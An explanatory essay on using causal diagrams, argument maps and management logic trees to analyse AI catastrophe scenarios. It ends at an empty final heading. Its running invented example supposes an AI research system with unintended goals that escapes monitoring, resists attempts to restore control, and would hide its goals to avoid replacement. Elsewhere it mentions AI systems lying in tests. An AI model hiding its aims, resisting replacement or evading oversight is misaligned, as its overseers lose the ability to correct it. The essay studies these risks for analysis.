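# Can structured causal diagrams make the analysis of AI catastrophe scenarios more reliable?

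## Why written scenarios of AI catastrophe can mislead

A scenario describes one way the future might go as a sequence of events. Military planners, oil companies and city governments have written scenarios for decades. The strategist Herman Kahn took the word from Hollywood while working at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, reportedly because he liked its emphasis on storytelling rather than forecasting. *Defining scenario* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2018) compared more than 400 full and partial definitions and found more agreement than complaints of confusion in the field suggest. By the shared definition, a scenario is a possible and plausible story about the future and the outside forces at work in it, and is one of a set of meaningful alternatives.

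A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, by which steps and under which conditions. It overlaps with a scenario but needs no dates or characters. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, use the term only for cases with an adversary who intends harm, such as a terrorist group. Other writers also apply it to an AI system that escapes its developer's control.

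Much of the argument over whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe relies on written scenarios, such as the well-known AI 2027. One proposal for improving the argument is to redraw each scenario as a diagram, with a box (a node) for each claim, event or variable and lines for the relations between them. Safety engineers have used such diagrams for half a century. Judging whether they would help with AI requires knowing how written scenarios can mislead.

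### Who asks for scenarios

Sceptics who hear that AI might end civilisation reasonably want to know how. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) shares the worry about AI but still thinks this demand is fair, citing Szilard and Einstein, who gave Roosevelt detailed claims about which materials would undergo fission and why, and did not ask him to trust a physicist's intuition. But Nielsen also describes three "persuasion paradoxes" that make the demand hard to meet. If a person can describe a route to disaster in detail, finding it did not take superhuman intelligence. A really convincing argument would probably move people to prevent the disaster. And people who can think of a workable route to extinction tend, sensibly, not to publish it. So the writer of an AI scenario often has to either describe steps that look easy to block or leave out the decisive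 step.

Regulators also ask for scenarios. Developers can comply with the European Union's AI Act by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI or by other means, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The code's safety chapter, available on the institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, commits developers of the most advanced models to write scenarios for each large-scale risk they identify (Measure 2.2), model the risk based on those scenarios (Measure 3.3), and estimate its probability and severity (Measure 3.4). Measure 3.3 calls for "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods" but doesn't name any, and the glossary defines "state of the art" only as the forefront of research, governance and technology. An estimate under Measure 3.4 may be a probability distribution or a single word such as "moderate".

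California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident of a listed kind, such as a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Large developers must publish how they assess whether a model could pose such a risk, but they choose the method. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, reports that the field has no consensus on the state of the art.

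### A story and its four claims

In one invented scenario, an AI system does most of the research at a leading developer, and training has left it with goals that nobody at the company intended. The monitoring team reads the system's work every day. Either the team sees nothing wrong, or it does see something and the executives, with a rival a few weeks behind, keep the system running. The company eventually tries to take back control but fails, and catastrophe follows.

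Without its descriptive detail, the story is as follows. The system has goals the developer did not intend (B). Either monitoring does not reveal them (C), or it does and the developer runs the system anyway (R). Nobody can restore control afterwards (D), and the catastrophe follows.

### Detail that persuades and lowers the odds

The best-documented problem with stories is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story more probable than a less detailed one that it entails. This violates a basic rule of probability. For any two events, P(A and B) ≤ P(B), because every case in which both happen is a case in which B happens.

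In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman named Linda to 142 undergraduates. She was a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. When asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, 85% chose the second. Medical expertise did little to prevent this error. When 103 internists ranked patients' likely symptoms, they put an unusual symptom paired with a typical one above the unusual symptom alone in 91% of cases on average.

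The forecasting experiments matter more for AI scenarios. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to estimate the probability of events in the following year. Some saw only an outcome, and others saw the same outcome with a possible cause. The first row below comes from 245 students. The other two come from 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most of these participants were professional analysts, many of whom had used scenarios in their work.

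| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Outcome alone | Outcome with cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |

The figures are geometric means. The absolute gaps are small, but the forecasters gave the invasion story more than three times the probability of the outcome it contains. A misreading of the bare outcome as "suspension without an invasion" cannot explain this because, as the forum post *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, each group saw only one statement and had nothing to contrast it with.

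In a further experiment, 58% of students thought a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. When the question combined one man's heart attack with a different man's age, the error rate fell to 29%. Much of the error therefore came from the causal link between age and heart attacks, and a catastrophe scenario consists largely of causal links. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are together, and that the first, higher figure raises their estimate of the second. In the invented story, it is easy to agree that a company with a rival a few weeks behind would run a suspect system. Adding the rival makes R more believable but the story less probable, since the company might have run the system for some other reason.

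Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors, so their error rates do not measure how often people go wrong in ordinary life. Other psychologists have argued that part of the Linda effect comes from how people interpret everyday words. Tversky and Kahneman also found that some changes to a problem reduced errors. In a version of the heart-attack question that asked for percentages, 65% of students erred. The rate fell to 31% when students first had to estimate how many of the men were over 55, to 25% when the question concerned 100 men rather than percentages, and to 11% with both changes. Making people look at the parts before judging the whole helped a good deal, and a diagram makes its reader do something similar. However, most attempts in the same paper to talk students out of the Linda error had little effect, which is a reason not to expect too much from this approach.

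### What the story leaves out

Prose also lets assumptions pass unnoticed, because a fluent narrator can join events with "then" and "finally" and few readers will stop to question the links. The invented story moves from "nobody can restore control" to "catastrophe follows" without explanation. That step assumes that pursuing the system's goals would do great harm and that the system has the means to pursue them. The story also assumes that the developer would learn of the goals only through monitoring, although an outside tester might find them.

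Published work has similar gaps. Touzet and colleagues find that the available AI scenarios usually deal with a single domain, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and usually don't cover the whole chain from the source of the danger to the harm. Jackson and colleagues add that writers on catastrophic AI risk mostly leave their uncertainty implicit, conveying it through narrative discussion or by telling several stories. Readers then cannot tell which steps the author thinks are nearly certain and which the author thinks are about as likely as not.

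The third problem, for which the evidence is thinner, is fixation on a single path. Tversky and Kahneman argue, citing earlier experiments, that judging probability by scenario favours an outcome reached through a sequence of likely steps over an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways. For example, a plan's success can be told as one story, while its failure could happen in many ways that each seem too unlikely to describe. Spaniol and Rowland's definition addresses this problem by requiring scenarios to come in sets, but a story of AI catastrophe that circulates alone lacks those alternatives.

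Fixation and the conjunction fallacy bias estimates in opposite directions. Suppose a reader gives a 50% probability to B, to "C or R" if B holds, and to D if both hold. The story then has a probability of at most 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, which is probably lower than it felt on reading. But that limit applies only to this route. The total probability of catastrophe across all routes could be higher, and refuting this story would not show that the others are unlikely. (Listing the routes one by one can cause a different error, the unpacking effect, in which people's estimates for the separate parts add up to more than they would give the whole.) So even if we know that a scenario has swayed someone, we can't tell from that alone whether they now overestimate or underestimate the probability of catastrophe.

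### The case for vivid scenarios

Scenarios are still worth writing despite these problems. Tversky and Kahneman say that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help set bounds on its probability, but they object to using them as the main way to assess probability. They also observe that forecasters have to balance how informative a forecast is against how likely it is to be right. For example, "inflation between 6% and 9%" may be more useful than "between 3% and 12%", though it is more likely to be wrong.

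Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, make the strongest case for detailed scenarios. They argue that the main obstacle in AI risk analysis is that analysts have not yet imagined many of the harms whose probability they would want to estimate. They take as their model an exercise that the US government sets for insurers. It describes a car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta and gives the quantity of explosive, the amount of radioactive caesium, and the speed and direction of the wind. Insurers must then estimate their losses. They need this detail to calculate anything, though nobody supposes that this exact attack is likely. The exercise reveals a gap when an insurer finds that it cannot work out its exposure.

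Carpenter and colleagues recommend that one group write the scenarios and an independent group estimate the probabilities and losses. They support this with a mathematical model, not a trial, but the advice fits the 1983 experiments well, because someone who has just made a story coherent is badly placed to judge how probable it is.

### Five meanings of "more reliable"

A diagram could improve an analysis in one respect and leave it no better, or worse, in another. Five tests are worth keeping apart.

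1. Coverage of routes: how many of the ways to the outcome does the analysis include? Nobody has the full list for AI, but systematic methods give a sense of scale. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) reports about 250 ways to a loss in one fairly simple arrangement of controls, generated with a language model's help and then grouped into about 30 types. The count plainly depends on how finely one slices.
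2. Logical coherence: do the claims and probabilities fit together? The conjunction rule is the simplest check. Passing it does not make the estimates true, since probability theory constrains how they relate to one another and seldom fixes any of them.
3. Agreement between analysts: do people who work separately from the same material produce similar structures and similar estimates? They may, of course, share a mistake.
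4. Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. Of the things an analyst calls 10% likely, about one in ten should occur. Human extinction offers no track record, so in practice this test applies to the smaller, earlier steps of a scenario.
5. Success at locating cruxes. A crux is a claim on which two people differ and which, if settled, would move their conclusions closer. Two people may quarrel about the invented story for an hour before noticing that they agree on B and C and differ only over D.

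### Causes and reasons

The diagrams on offer fall into a few families.

- A logic tree breaks an outcome or question into parts joined by stated relations such as AND and OR.
- A fault tree is a logic tree that works backwards from an unwanted event to the combinations of causes that would produce it.
- An event tree works forwards from a starting event through branching successes and failures.
- A causal map has arrows that mean "this helps to bring about that", with no numbers attached.
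- A causal loop diagram is a causal map that includes feedback, where an effect acts back on its own cause.
- A Bayesian network has no loops, and each node has probabilities that depend on the nodes pointing to it.
- An argument map has lines that mean "this is a reason for, or an objection to, that".

Argument maps are easy to confuse with causal diagrams because both consist of boxes and arrows, but the arrows mean different things. Suppose a tester catches an AI system lying about its aims. In a causal diagram, the arrow runs from the system's unintended goals to the lie, because the goals produced it. In an argument map, the arrow runs from the lie to the claim that the system has unintended goals, because the lie is a reason to believe the claim. Someone who confuses the two might conclude that training the system to stop lying in tests would remove the danger, when it might only remove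 the evidence and leave the goals in place.

The literature on AI freely mixes chains of causes with chains of reasons. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a collection of scenarios in which people lose control of AI, includes both. In one scenario, AI systems black out large areas to balance the electricity grid, while another is a deductive argument with five premises. Touzet and colleagues similarly distinguish a causal model of how harm could occur from a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. They think the causal model should supply material for the safety case, but that a safety case cannot replace the model because the person writing it did not set out to list the ways things could go wrong.

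## Breaking a scenario into separate claims

Anyone drawing a diagram of causes or reasons first has to decide what goes in each box. A sentence taken from a story rarely fits, because it usually makes several claims at once. For example, the invented story about the AI research system might describe its monitoring this way: "Humans remained in the loop, but the system worked so fast that their approval became a formality." If a reader rates this sentence "about 60% likely", the rating doesn't show which claim the reader doubts.

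### One claim to a box

Under a definition proposed in 2026 for mapping AI scenarios, an atomic claim is the smallest statement that someone could dispute by itself at the analyst's chosen level of detail. It concerns one particular actor or system and one state, comparison or change. A reader should be able to assign it a single degree of confidence without having to accept any other statement. If a reader could accept one part and reject another, the analyst should split the claim again.

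"Humans remain in the loop" breaks into five claims:

1. A person has a place in the chain of decision.
2. That person receives the information needed to evaluate the decision.
3. That person has time to act before the decision takes effect.
4. That person has the authority to refuse.
5. A refusal changes what happens.

A company could truthfully announce the first while lacking the other four. In the invented story, control fails at different points depending on the branch. In one branch, monitoring shows nothing wrong, so the team lacks the information it needs. In another, the team sees trouble but doesn't have the authority to stop the system, and the executives keep it running. Better monitoring tools would help only in the first branch.

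The rest of the sentence contains three more claims: the system produces decisions faster than people can evaluate them, people approve nearly all of them, and they do so because of the speed. The words "so fast that" express the third claim. Someone could accept the first two and reject the third, since people might approve nearly all the decisions because the decisions are good. A list of claims therefore has to include the causal links between events as well as the events.

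Splitting a scenario into claims can also lose the connection between them. Each of the five claims might be true of some decision while no decision satisfies all five. For example, reviewers might have plenty of time for routine decisions but real authority only over urgent ones. Confirming each claim therefore doesn't show that all five are true together unless they refer to the same person and the same decision.

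### Premises that nobody wrote down

Twardy's *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking* gives two rules from Neil Thomason for finding missing steps in an argument. The Rabbit Rule requires every meaningful term in a conclusion to appear in each reason for it, so if a conclusion is about rabbits, each reason must mention rabbits. The Holding Hands rule requires every meaningful term in a premise to appear again, either in another premise of the same reason or in the conclusion.

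The rules reveal the gap between lost control and catastrophe in the invented story. The word "catastrophe" appears only in the conclusion, which breaks the Rabbit Rule. An analyst might add the premise "if nobody can restore control of a system with unintended goals, catastrophe follows". But "unintended goals" appears nowhere else in the argument, so Holding Hands requires another premise, that this system has such goals.

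The argument now passes both rules, but the first added premise is far too strong. Unintended goals might be harmless, or the system might have no means of pursuing them. Twardy warns that people who supply hidden premises usually make them too strong, and so attribute to the author a view the author never held. Students mapping a text on cognitive bias wrote "People see what they expect", which describes delusion. The author meant something closer to "people interpret ambiguous evidence in their own favour". A fairer repair of the story would add two separate premises, one stating that the goals are harmful and the other that the system has the means to pursue them. The analyst has to work out such premises, because the rules show only that something is missing.

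*Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) uses a dashed border to mark any premise that the analyst supplied, so readers can tell the author's claims from the analyst's guesses. Its maps also group claims that support a conclusion only when combined. "Socrates is human" and "all humans are mortal" form one reason for thinking Socrates is mortal, because neither supports that conclusion alone. Twardy found that students' most common mistake was to draw such claims as separate reasons, as if each supported the conclusion by itself. In the story, harmful goals and the means to pursue them support the step only together, so the step fails if either is refuted.

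### When to stop splitting

Twardy enforced the rules strictly for the first weeks of a course, then let students skip trivial premises such as "a hare is a rabbit", advising them to work the step out if they were unsure. In a scenario, it is sensible to stop splitting a claim when nobody in the dispute would answer its parts differently. An official deciding whether to fund monitoring tools may want separate claims about what the system writes down, what reviewers read and what they understand, but the claim that a reviewer exists can stay whole.

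The most obvious drawback of going further is the time it takes. Twardy estimates that carefully mapping a two-paragraph argument takes 30 minutes or more, and needed over an hour for a familiar argument of Hume's. At half an hour per two paragraphs, a hundred-paragraph scenario would take 25 hours.

Large maps are also hard to absorb. In *An examination of the effects of argument mapping on students' memory*, Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2013) gave 286 students 15 minutes to study an argument of either 30 or 50 statements, as a map or as text, and then tested them all on the same 12 points. Map readers averaged 10.8 out of 24 with the small argument and 6.5 with the large one, while text readers averaged 7.8 and 5.3. This is only indirect evidence against splitting, because the large argument contained more material, whereas splitting divides the same material into more statements.

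A more worrying problem is that splitting an argument into more boxes can make it more persuasive. *How number and size of text boxes in argument diagrams affect opinions* (2018) reports four experiments. In the first, participants saw empty diagrams, imagined that the boxes held arguments, and tended to choose the side with more or larger boxes. In the others, the boxes held real arguments. Content then mattered a great deal, but the number of boxes still had an effect. An analyst who spreads the case for catastrophe over twelve boxes and leaves the main objection in one may therefore sway readers without adding a reason. Breaking down both sides in equal detail would reduce the problem.

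### Disputes about words

Some claims are hard to split because people disagree about what they mean. A project team at a 2026 research camp on AI safety set out to build a tree of the assumptions behind arguments for AI doom, with a probability for each. The top node was "Dangerous AI occurs". The branch on the AI model's capacities grew to a dozen nodes. The branch on the outside world had only two, "conducive human policy" and "sustained capacity for development". One participant thought both were arguably certain already, so giving them probabilities would add little.

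The same participant tried to fit the standard concepts of AI safety into the tree and kept running into questions that no forecast could answer, such as what counts as a goal, whether an indifferent system is misaligned, and which capabilities make a system dangerous. The participant concluded that the work had stalled because the team had never agreed on what it was talking about, and that arguments for doom often treat definitional claims as empirical ones.

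An empirical claim is about how things are, and a definitional claim is about how to use a word. If two people agree on every fact about a system, including what it did, what it can do and whom it hurt, but still disagree over whether it is "dangerous", they are disagreeing about the word, and more evidence won't help. For example, two forecasters might both give a 90% chance that AI will enable a billion-dollar cyberattack and a 5% chance that it will kill most people. Asked for the probability of "dangerous AI", one might answer 90% and the other 5% because they define "dangerous" differently, even though they agree on how likely each outcome is.

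Thomason's rules don't catch a word that changes meaning, because they check only whether words recur. In Twardy's counterexample, a crust of bread is better than nothing, and nothing is better than steak, so a crust of bread is better than steak. Every term recurs, but "nothing" means something different in each premise. The meaning of "dangerous" can shift in the same way in an argument that starts with a model that is good at hacking and ends with the fall of civilisation.

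The participant's own solution was to define the terms first. By this definition, AI is dangerous if it makes harmful conditions worsen faster than they already were, and doom occurs when that worsening also outpaces people's ability to correct it. The participant dropped an earlier threshold of irrecoverable harm because any threshold is debatable. The new definitions are usefully explicit, but they change the question. The participant accepts that harmful AI, so defined, already exists in recommendation algorithms and automated trading. Without a threshold, even a mild decline that people never manage to halt would count as doom. Someone worried about human extinction gets no answer from such a tree. A debatable threshold seems better than none. The figure of 50 people killed or seriously injured in California's SB 53, for example, is arbitrary, but it is clear what it includes.

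Many claims are partly definitional and partly empirical. Whether "the system has goals the developer did not intend" is true depends both on what the system does and on what counts as a goal. An analyst can replace this claim with something observable, such as "in at least 1% of tests, the system continues a task after being told to stop". Forecasters routinely do this. They might turn "AI can replace most human workers" into the claim that by 2030 a system will complete, unaided, more than 80% of the tasks in a named collection, each of which takes an expert over a week. Anyone can check this in 2030, but a system could pass while employers kept their staff, because jobs involve more than such tasks. The precise claim is evidence for the vague one, so a careful diagram would include both and mark the link between them as open to dispute.

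### The evidence on argument mapping

The nearest experimental evidence comes from university courses in which students draw argument maps of short texts. In one of the better studies, by Cullen and colleagues, 105 first-year Princeton students took a 12-week seminar over several years, mapping arguments from philosophy papers. They worked in small groups, spent about five and a half hours a week on problem sets and received detailed individual feedback. The 56 control students took the ordinary curriculum, and most of them had wanted a place in the seminar.

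Both groups took logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, at the start and end of the semester. Seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly the second time, and controls 0.5 more. The effect size was d = 0.71, so the average seminar student improved more than roughly three-quarters of the controls did. In a separate comparison, a grader who did not know which students had written which essays scored 15 seminar students' essays well above 44 essays from a lecture course.

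The researchers could not assign students at random. The controls also began with slightly higher scores, and adjusting for this reduced the seminar's advantage from 2.1 questions to 1.5. A larger problem is that the controls had no special training in analysing arguments, so the design cannot show how much of the improvement came from the maps, as Cullen and colleagues acknowledge.

Earlier results from Melbourne look even better. Twardy, then a novice teacher, took over an argument mapping course of about 135 students from its developer, Tim van Gelder. The class gained 0.72 standard deviations on the California Critical Thinking Skills Test, against about 0.8 under van Gelder, so the developer's enthusiasm can't explain most of the effect. But there was no control group. *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (van Gelder, 2015) pooled 26 studies that tested students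 before and after a semester of mapping, and found an average gain of about 0.7, or 0.85 in the 15 studies with the most intensive mapping. For comparison, van Gelder cites gains of 0.11 for a semester at university and 0.34 for critical thinking courses in general.

These comparisons mix studies of different designs. Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical Thinking as an Instructional Goal* (2023) cites a large meta-analysis of critical thinking teaching in which before-and-after studies found an average effect of 0.39 and true experiments found 0.30. Weaker designs therefore seem to inflate the results, but not by enough to explain the gap between 0.34 and 0.7. The choice of test may matter more. Cullen and colleagues cite studies in which mapping students took both tests, and the effect on the LSAT questions was only a third of the effect on the California test. At that ratio, a gain of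 0.7 on the California test would be less than 0.25 on the LSAT questions.

### Is it the diagram?

In *Improving critical thinking using web based argument mapping exercises with automated feedback*, Butchart, Forster and colleagues (2009) came closer to isolating the effect of the maps. They taught much the same course at Monash University in five ways, one per semester, and measured students' gains on the California test.

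| Version of the course | Students | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping with automated feedback | 43 | 0.45 |
| Peer instruction | 40 | 0.40 |
| Mapping without automated feedback | 41 | 0.22 |
| Standard course | 65 | 0.19 |
| Exercises in open-minded thinking | 49 | 0.14 |

In peer instruction, students answer a question during a lecture, try to persuade a neighbour and then answer again. This worked about as well as mapping with instant feedback, while mapping without that feedback worked little better than the standard course. The groups were too small, and too likely to differ in other ways, for firm conclusions, but the results suggest that drawing the map is not what produces most of the benefit.

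Outlining is a fairer comparison for argument mapping, because an indented list also makes students separate claims from reasons. In *The promotion of critical thinking skills through argument mapping* (2011), a controlled trial with 81 psychology students, one group learned mapping, another outlining and a third neither. After eight weeks, both trained groups beat the controls on some skills but did not differ significantly from each other. With about 27 students per group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate advantage for maps. Dwyer and colleagues found a similar pattern for memory in a randomised experiment with 136 students. Those who completed a partly blank map averaged 9.4 out of 24 on a recall test, compared with 7.8 for those who completed an outline and 4.8 for those who wrote a summary. The gap between maps and outlines could have been due to chance, and the researchers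 suggest that arranging claims in a hierarchy matters most.

This fits what the method's own advocates say. In *How do you help your students to achieve really worthwhile gains*, van Gelder (2006) calls "lots of practice" the most important ingredient and values maps as a good setting for it. In *The Use of Argument Mapping in Improving Critical Thinking*, van der Brugge (2018), who took part in the Princeton study, reviewed a later Melbourne project that had mixed results and concluded that mapping probably succeeds as a teaching aid.

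One small experiment tested argument maps without practice or feedback. In *Short Report on Initial Polarization/Argument Visualization Study*, Cullen and Sharma randomly assigned online participants to read an argument about a wall on the US–Mexico border as prose or as an argument map. Among prose readers, opponents of the wall rated the argument as less intelligent than supporters did. Among map readers, that gap disappeared. It returned among participants who saw a jumbled map with the same claims in meaningless positions, so putting claims in boxes was not enough to produce the effect. This is a pilot on one topic, with several outcomes and subgroups, and it needs replication. If the result holds up, it would matter for AI, where each camp mostly reads the other's arguments as long prose.

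*Charting the field* (Chang, Lin and Hwang, 2025) reports that robust evidence for argument visualisation is still scarce and that there have been few large controlled experiments.

### From analysing arguments to judging the future

Even a decisive trial of this kind would test only part of what analysing an AI scenario requires. An LSAT question supplies a complete passage and has a correct answer, so a student succeeds by seeing what follows from the text. Someone assessing an AI scenario must also judge whether its claims are true and think of routes to catastrophe that its author never mentioned. A student could map the invented story correctly without knowing how often a company with a rival a few weeks behind would shut down a suspect system. The mapping studies provide evidence about logical coherence, and perhaps about finding cruxes, but they did not measure calibration or the coverage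 of routes.

Mapping an argument can expose certain mistakes. Twardy's third-year students studied a theory that people often act against their stated beliefs. The evidence included hotels and restaurants that had welcomed Chinese guests but later said in a survey that they would not serve them. Most of the students drew the theory as a reason to believe the survey results, although the results were meant to support the theory. They had confused an explanation with a reason, a mistake a teacher might never have noticed in prose, where "because" can introduce either. Most students corrected themselves within one or two maps.

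The courses are less reassuring about whether analysts will agree. When Twardy's students mapped a three-sentence letter to a newspaper, they disagreed even about its conclusion, although most improved by mid-semester. Butchart and colleagues note that an argument often has more than one correct map. Two people who split the same AI scenario into claims will therefore probably produce different lists, and it would help to compare them before drawing any arrows.

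## Linking causes to effects: logic trees and causal maps in management

Two analysts can accept the same claims and still disagree about what causes what. Managers have the same problem when a factory keeps missing its deadlines and each department blames another. Eliyahu Goldratt, an Israeli physicist who turned to management, developed one of the most detailed procedures for diagramming causes. His Theory of Constraints began around 1980 as a way of scheduling production. Its central idea is that a company, like a chain, is limited by its weakest link (the constraint).

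Managers can usually find the constraint by walking around the factory if it is a machine, but if it is a policy or a habit, Goldratt's followers use a set of diagrams called the thinking processes. Mabin, in *Goldratt's "Theory of Constraints" Thinking Processes*, explains that users draw only the parts of the organisation that bear on its current problems, to decide what to change, what to change it to and how to bring the change about.

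### Sufficient causes and necessary conditions

The diagrams distinguish between sufficient and necessary conditions, which everyday speech tends to blur. A condition is sufficient for an outcome if the outcome follows whenever the condition holds. It is necessary if the outcome never occurs without it. Fire needs heat, fuel and oxygen, so each is necessary, but only the three together are sufficient. A lit match may supply the heat, but it isn't necessary, because a spark could supply it instead.

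Sufficient-cause diagrams use the form "if A, then C". Mabin lists three versions: A alone is enough to cause C, A and B are enough only when they occur together, or A and B contribute separately to C and their combined contributions are enough. Necessary-condition diagrams use the form "in order to have A, we must have B".

The difference matters for prevention, because removing a necessary condition always prevents the outcome, while removing one sufficient cause may leave others that can still produce it. The system's unintended goals are necessary for the events in the invented story, but not for catastrophe in general, since a system that did exactly what a malicious owner wanted could also cause one.

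### The diagrams as a procedure

The work starts with a current reality tree, which traces visible problems back to their causes. The analyst lists these problems, called undesirable effects, proposes a cause for each, and then looks for deeper causes. In an example in Doggett's study, described below, factory operators don't follow written procedures. The tree's boxes include the operators' wish to look experienced, their view that written procedures are for beginners, and a company that doesn't value standard ways of working. The analyst tries to find, if possible, a core problem that produces at least 70% of the undesirable effects.

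Someone inside the invented company could draw such a tree months before the catastrophe. The undesirable effects might be that reviewers approve work they have had no time to read, nobody acts on the monitoring team's warnings, and tests get shorter with each new model. All three might stem from a pay system that rewards staff for staying ahead of the rival.

Core problems often persist because two reasonable aims conflict, and the "evaporating cloud" is a five-box diagram of such a conflict. *TOC Reference Sheet* (Camp, 2013) gives a question for each box, which the executives could answer as follows. The shared objective is a company that survives and does no great harm. One need is to avoid running a dangerous system, which creates pressure to shut it down. The other need is to stay ahead of the rival, which creates pressure to keep it running. The analyst then writes out the assumptions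 behind each arrow and looks for one that is false or that the company could make false. The arrow from "stay ahead" to "keep it running" depends on the assumption that no other system could do the research. If the company kept an older, better-understood system ready to take over, a shutdown would slow its research less.

Goldratt calls such a solution an injection. To build a future reality tree, participants assume that the company has adopted the injection and work forwards to see whether it produces the desired effects. They also look for harmful side effects, called negative branches, and add actions to "trim" them. In the story, the injection would make the executives more willing to shut down a suspect system. But if the system learned of the plan, it would have more reason to hide its goals, because discovery would now lead to its replacement. The remedy for R (the company runs the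 system despite a warning) would then make C (monitoring reveals nothing) more likely. The company might trim that branch by keeping the plan out of anything the system reads.

The prerequisite tree goes back to necessary conditions. Its users list the obstacles to the injection, find a condition that would overcome each one and put the conditions in order. For example, if nobody at the company has the authority to order the switch to the older system, the company has to settle who does before staff can rehearse the switch. A final diagram, the transition tree, turns the ordered conditions into a step-by-step plan.

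The method takes a lot of work. Mabin, who favours it, calls it "exhaustive (and exhausting)". According to the TOC Institute's *TOC Thinking Process (TP Tools)*, users traditionally went through it in a two-week workshop.

### Eight objections to one arrow

Users check every arrow against a set of rules called the categories of legitimate reservation. Balderstone lists eight categories in *Increasing User Confidence in System Dynamics Models*. The arrow tested here runs from "a rival is a few weeks behind" to "the executives keep the suspect system running".

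1. Clarity: does everyone understand the words? "Keep running" could mean giving the system full access to the company's computers, or confining it to a sealed machine with no network connection. This exposes a real gap, because control over a sealed machine is much easier to restore.
2. Entity existence: is each box a single, complete idea, and is it true? Executives act on what they believe, and they may misjudge a rival. The first box should therefore be "the executives believe that a rival is a few weeks behind". This gap is also real, since better information about the rival might change the decision.
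3. Causality existence: does the cause really lead to the effect? Balderstone advises reading the arrow aloud exactly as drawn. "A rival is a few weeks behind, so the executives keep the suspect system running" sounds plausible, but only evidence about how companies behave in that position could settle the matter.
4. Cause insufficiency: is the cause enough without help? According to Balderstone, this is reputedly the most common fault. Here the executives must also believe that a shutdown would cost them their lead and that the warning doesn't justify the loss, and no board or regulator can be in a position to overrule them. These are three missing boxes, and each suggests a way to prevent the outcome.
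5. Additional cause: could something else produce the same effect? Executives with no rival might keep the system running because customers depend on it. The gap is real, because a truce between the two companies would leave this route open.
6. Cause-effect reversal: does the arrow point the wrong way? This check catches a reason drawn as a cause. A reader might infer from the executives' decision that they feared a rival, but the decision did not put the rival there. The arrow survives.
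7. Predicted effect existence: if the cause is real, what else should be visible? If rivalry drives such decisions, companies should also shorten their safety tests when a competitor gets close and lengthen them when their lead grows. Nobody can check this in an invented company, but someone could look for it in real ones.
8. Tautology: is the effect the only evidence for the cause? The arrow would be circular if its first box were "irresistible competitive pressure" and the only sign of that pressure were that the executives gave in. It is not circular as drawn, because an analyst can estimate the rival's lag separately.

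Practitioners differ slightly on the list. Youngman (2003), in *Categories of Legitimate Reservation*, has seven rules and leaves out reversal. He defines an additional cause as one that adds to the size of the effect when neither cause could account for it alone, while Balderstone defines it as another cause that could produce the effect. Suppose the executives keep the system running because of pressure from both the rival and the customers. On Youngman's definition, removing either pressure might be enough to change their minds, but on Balderstone's the company would have to remove both. A plain arrow from each box doesn't show which is meant. Fault trees use AND and OR symbols to make this distinction.

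The rules also govern how people object. A critic has to name the rule and give the reason, as in "I have an Additional Cause reservation", and may not call the diagram "just plain wrong". Balderstone expects this to draw out what critics know without offending whoever drew the diagram. That would be useful in debates about AI catastrophe, where each camp tends to dismiss the other's scenarios entirely. But the support for this approach comes from argument and from someone who wrote a manual on the method, not from an experiment.

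### Issue trees and fishbones

Management consultants use a simpler diagram, the issue tree, which splits a question into smaller questions and splits those again. The branches at each level should not overlap and should together cover the whole question. Consultants call this rule MECE, short for "mutually exclusive, collectively exhaustive".

The rule exposes a gap in the invented story. A developer can lose control of a system with unintended goals in three ways: it does not learn of the goals in time, it learns of them but keeps the system running, or it learns of them and acts at once but fails. These cases do not overlap, and they cover every possibility. The story includes only the first two. It omits the third, in which the developer does everything right after the warning but is still too late, so braver executives would not have helped.

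AI catastrophe as a whole is harder to divide so neatly. *We made a map of the Doom Debate*, a post by the 2026 research-camp team, describes a tree in which each node covers one family of doom scenarios and excludes every other node on its level. Each node has two figures, the likelihood of the scenario and the likelihood of doom if it happens. Exclusive branches allow the results to be added without counting any future twice. But the real scenarios overlap, since a group might use AI to seize power and later lose control of it. The post also describes its nodes as independent. In probability theory, scenarios that exclude one another cannot be independent, because learning that one has happened rules out the rest.

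Covering every route to catastrophe is also difficult. An "other" branch makes any tree complete but doesn't specify what it contains. A list of known routes would help, but the field has no consolidated overview of how people have modelled existential risks from AI, according to *Solving the Right Problem*, a systematic review of threat models by the Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute.

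The fishbone diagram, which the Japanese quality expert Kaoru Ishikawa promoted, puts the problem at the head of a fish and possible causes along its bones, grouped under headings such as people, methods and machinery. The headings help a group look beyond its favourite explanation. But the headings can overlap (poor training could go under people or methods), and the bones don't show which causes have to occur together to produce the problem.

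### Which diagram finds better causes?

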